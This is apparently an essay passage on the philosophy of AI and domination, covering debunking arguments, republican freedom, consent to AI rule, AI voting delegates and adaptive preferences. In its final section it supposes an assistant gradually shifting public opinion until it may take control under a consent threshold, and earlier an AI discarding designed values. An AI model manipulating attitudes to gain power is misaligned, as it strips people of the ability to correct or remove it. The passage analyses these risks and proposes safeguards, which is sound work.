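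Some debunking arguments apply to all moral values, and others only to particular ones. An argument against all of them would also undermine the value of helping people, leaving a designer with no values to give an AI. Philosophers such as Sharon Street answer that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, in which case the origin of an attitude need not discredit it. Dale and Saad doubt that this solves the problem, since people might give up some attitudes if they learned where those attitudes came from.

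Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue more narrowly that evolution undercuts selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone. If they are right, evolution casts more doubt on "nobody should dominate me" than on "nobody should dominate anyone". But there is less historical evidence that the impartial principle is a human universal, because many people who escaped their masters went on to keep slaves or rule others.

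An AI might also encounter such an argument after its release and abandon a value that its designers meant it to keep. Dale and Saad think hiding the arguments would be a difficult way to prevent this, because a capable system could find them or work them out. Training a system to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since it might discard people's attachment to friends and family as mere tribalism. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views each carry some weight.

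Suppose a debunking argument cuts a system's confidence that domination is wrong from 90 per cent to 20. If the system weighs each moral view by its probability and by what is at stake, 20 per cent is still enough to favour restraint, if the harm from each kind of error is the same as before. If it follows only the view it finds most likely, it may drop the restraint. How a system handles moral doubt could therefore matter more than how strongly it believes that domination is wrong.

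### Power that nobody minds

Republicans would apply the rule regardless of anyone's feelings. On Pettit's definition, unchecked power makes people unfree even if its holder never uses it and they never resent it. Hamilton, who applies this view to AI, adds the case of a spouse who keeps praising a belligerent partner to avoid an outburst. No outburst comes, and a system that counted injuries and complaints would record none, even though the spouse chooses every word out of fear of the partner.

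The best practical argument for this position is that checks on power are easier to verify than feelings. An auditor can check whether users can switch a system off, appeal its decisions or move to a competitor, without having to guess whether their silence comes from fear. The rule also protects people whose resentment has faded, who are the least likely to protect themselves.

Critics of the republican view of freedom, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that freedom depends on actual and likely interference. It seems odd to call everyone on a street unfree because a strong neighbour could hurt them, if he is very unlikely to do it. A republican can answer that the law checks the neighbour. A powerful AI might have no such check, and a prediction that it is unlikely to interfere is only as good as the evidence about how it will behave.

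Some republicans see a place for AI in government. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination. They reason that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less room for discretion, and does not become harsher through tiredness or hunger. A benefits claimant who now depends on an official's mood might well be freer under a fixed, public rule.

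This works for a simple program that applies the same rule to everyone, but less well for a language model, which interprets its instructions and may treat similar cases differently. If the people who build or run the system can change it at will, they also have the power that the official used to have. Sparks and Jayaram accept that citizens must be able to challenge the algorithm's decisions and have equal influence over those in charge of it, so their argument supports automation under public control but not rule by an AI that nobody can correct.

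### Choosing to defer

Others hold that informed people may decide to let an AI rule them. Patients often tell a doctor to do whatever seems best, and more than a quarter of participants in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues would pay to have somebody else choose. An AI that refused such a request out of respect for people's independence would be paternalistic, because it would be putting its theory of freedom above the person's own judgement.

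Much of this disagreement disappears if people can change their minds. Someone who lets an AI manage his pension but can dismiss it next month still has a check on it, so a republican has little reason to object.

The remaining disagreement is about consent that nobody can withdraw. A person might want to bind himself permanently because he expects to be weak later, or because a permanent ruler could make plans that a temporary one could not. But he would be choosing for a future self who may know more, and agreeing to one version of an AI doesn't mean agreeing to every update. If he comes to depend on the AI, he could also lose the ability to leave without anyone taking it away, for example by forgetting how to manage his own money.

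Government raises a further problem, because one person's consent doesn't bind another. In a town of 1,000 people, 700 might be happy for an AI to rule while 300 mind. The 300 would lose a total of 6,000 units if the AI took control, while the 700 would lose a total of 700 if it held back needlessly. A referendum would still put the AI in charge. Democracies accept that majorities will sometimes get their way, partly because the losers can try to reverse the result, which they couldn't do if no one could remove the AI.

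A less drastic proposal is to give each citizen an AI delegate. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained language models on Brazilian volunteers' choices between policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. The models predicted the volunteers' other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone agreed with the candidate on their own side. Accuracy makes a delegate useful, but the delegate is answerable to the citizen only if the citizen can see how it voted and overrule it.

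### Wants that fit the cage

Consent means less when people have had few alternatives, because a lack of options can shape what they want. Wants shaped this way are called adaptive preferences. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. La Boétie's subjects, who had never known freedom and obeyed without regret, would be an example on a larger scale. An AI that only gave such people what they wanted would leave them under the same rule.

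London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, avoid relying on wants alone by using the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. It judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. In London and Heidari's notation, a person's way of life is

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* is the person's resources, *s* is social conditions, and *c* is personal characteristics such as health. The function *f* is how the person uses the resources. The person's freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the ways of life they could reach by choosing differently.

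Two women might both stay at home and report the same satisfaction, even though one could take a job tomorrow and the other's husband would stop her. They have the same *b*, but the second woman has a much smaller *Q*. A system that measured only satisfaction would miss this difference. It might also record a success if it made life at home more pleasant for both women while making it harder for either to leave.

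People can have many options and still be dominated, since a kind master may allow a slave to do almost anything. London and Heidari treat domination as a moral failure distinct from unjustified paternalism. A designer would have to ask both what people can do and who could take those options away.

The concept of adaptive preferences can also be abused. A system that attributed every contented answer to oppression could never learn that anyone was content, and it might take charge of people's lives in order to free them. When an AI suspects that a preference is adaptive, a safer response is to add options without removing any. If the second woman gets a real chance to work and still prefers to stay at home, the AI has much less reason to doubt her. She may need time to learn what the new option is like, so the AI should not treat her first answer as final.

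### When an AI changes the attitude

A system that measures people's attitudes can also change them, which would be a serious weakness in a default that ends once few enough people mind. Suppose 60 per cent of people mind being under an AI's control. They all consult a popular assistant that presents AI government in a slightly favourable light, and each year the share who mind falls by a tenth. After 25 years it is just over 4 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent threshold. The system could then take control without breaking the rule.

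Nobody would have to intend this. A company that trained its assistant to please users might find that reassuring answers about AI scored well. People might also grow used to an assistant that was simply helpful. A change of mind that comes from good experience deserves more weight than one that comes from a sales pitch, but the two could look the same from the outside.

Familiarity does not seem to have had this effect in the United States so far. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, but overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46 per cent. Daily users were almost as likely to be worried as everyone else. Less than two years is a short time, though, and confidence did change within each party, falling from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rising from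 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Attitudes to AI can evidently change a lot for reasons that have little to do with how much people mind being dominated.

Designers could reduce the risk by not letting a system gain power from changes in opinion that it may have caused. A body independent of the developer could measure those changes. It could also introduce an assistant in some randomly chosen towns a year or two before others, and compare what people in each group think of AI control. If people became more accepting of AI control only in the towns with the assistant, the change would not count as permission until researchers knew how the assistant had caused it. The comparison has to come early, while there are still towns where people have not used the system.
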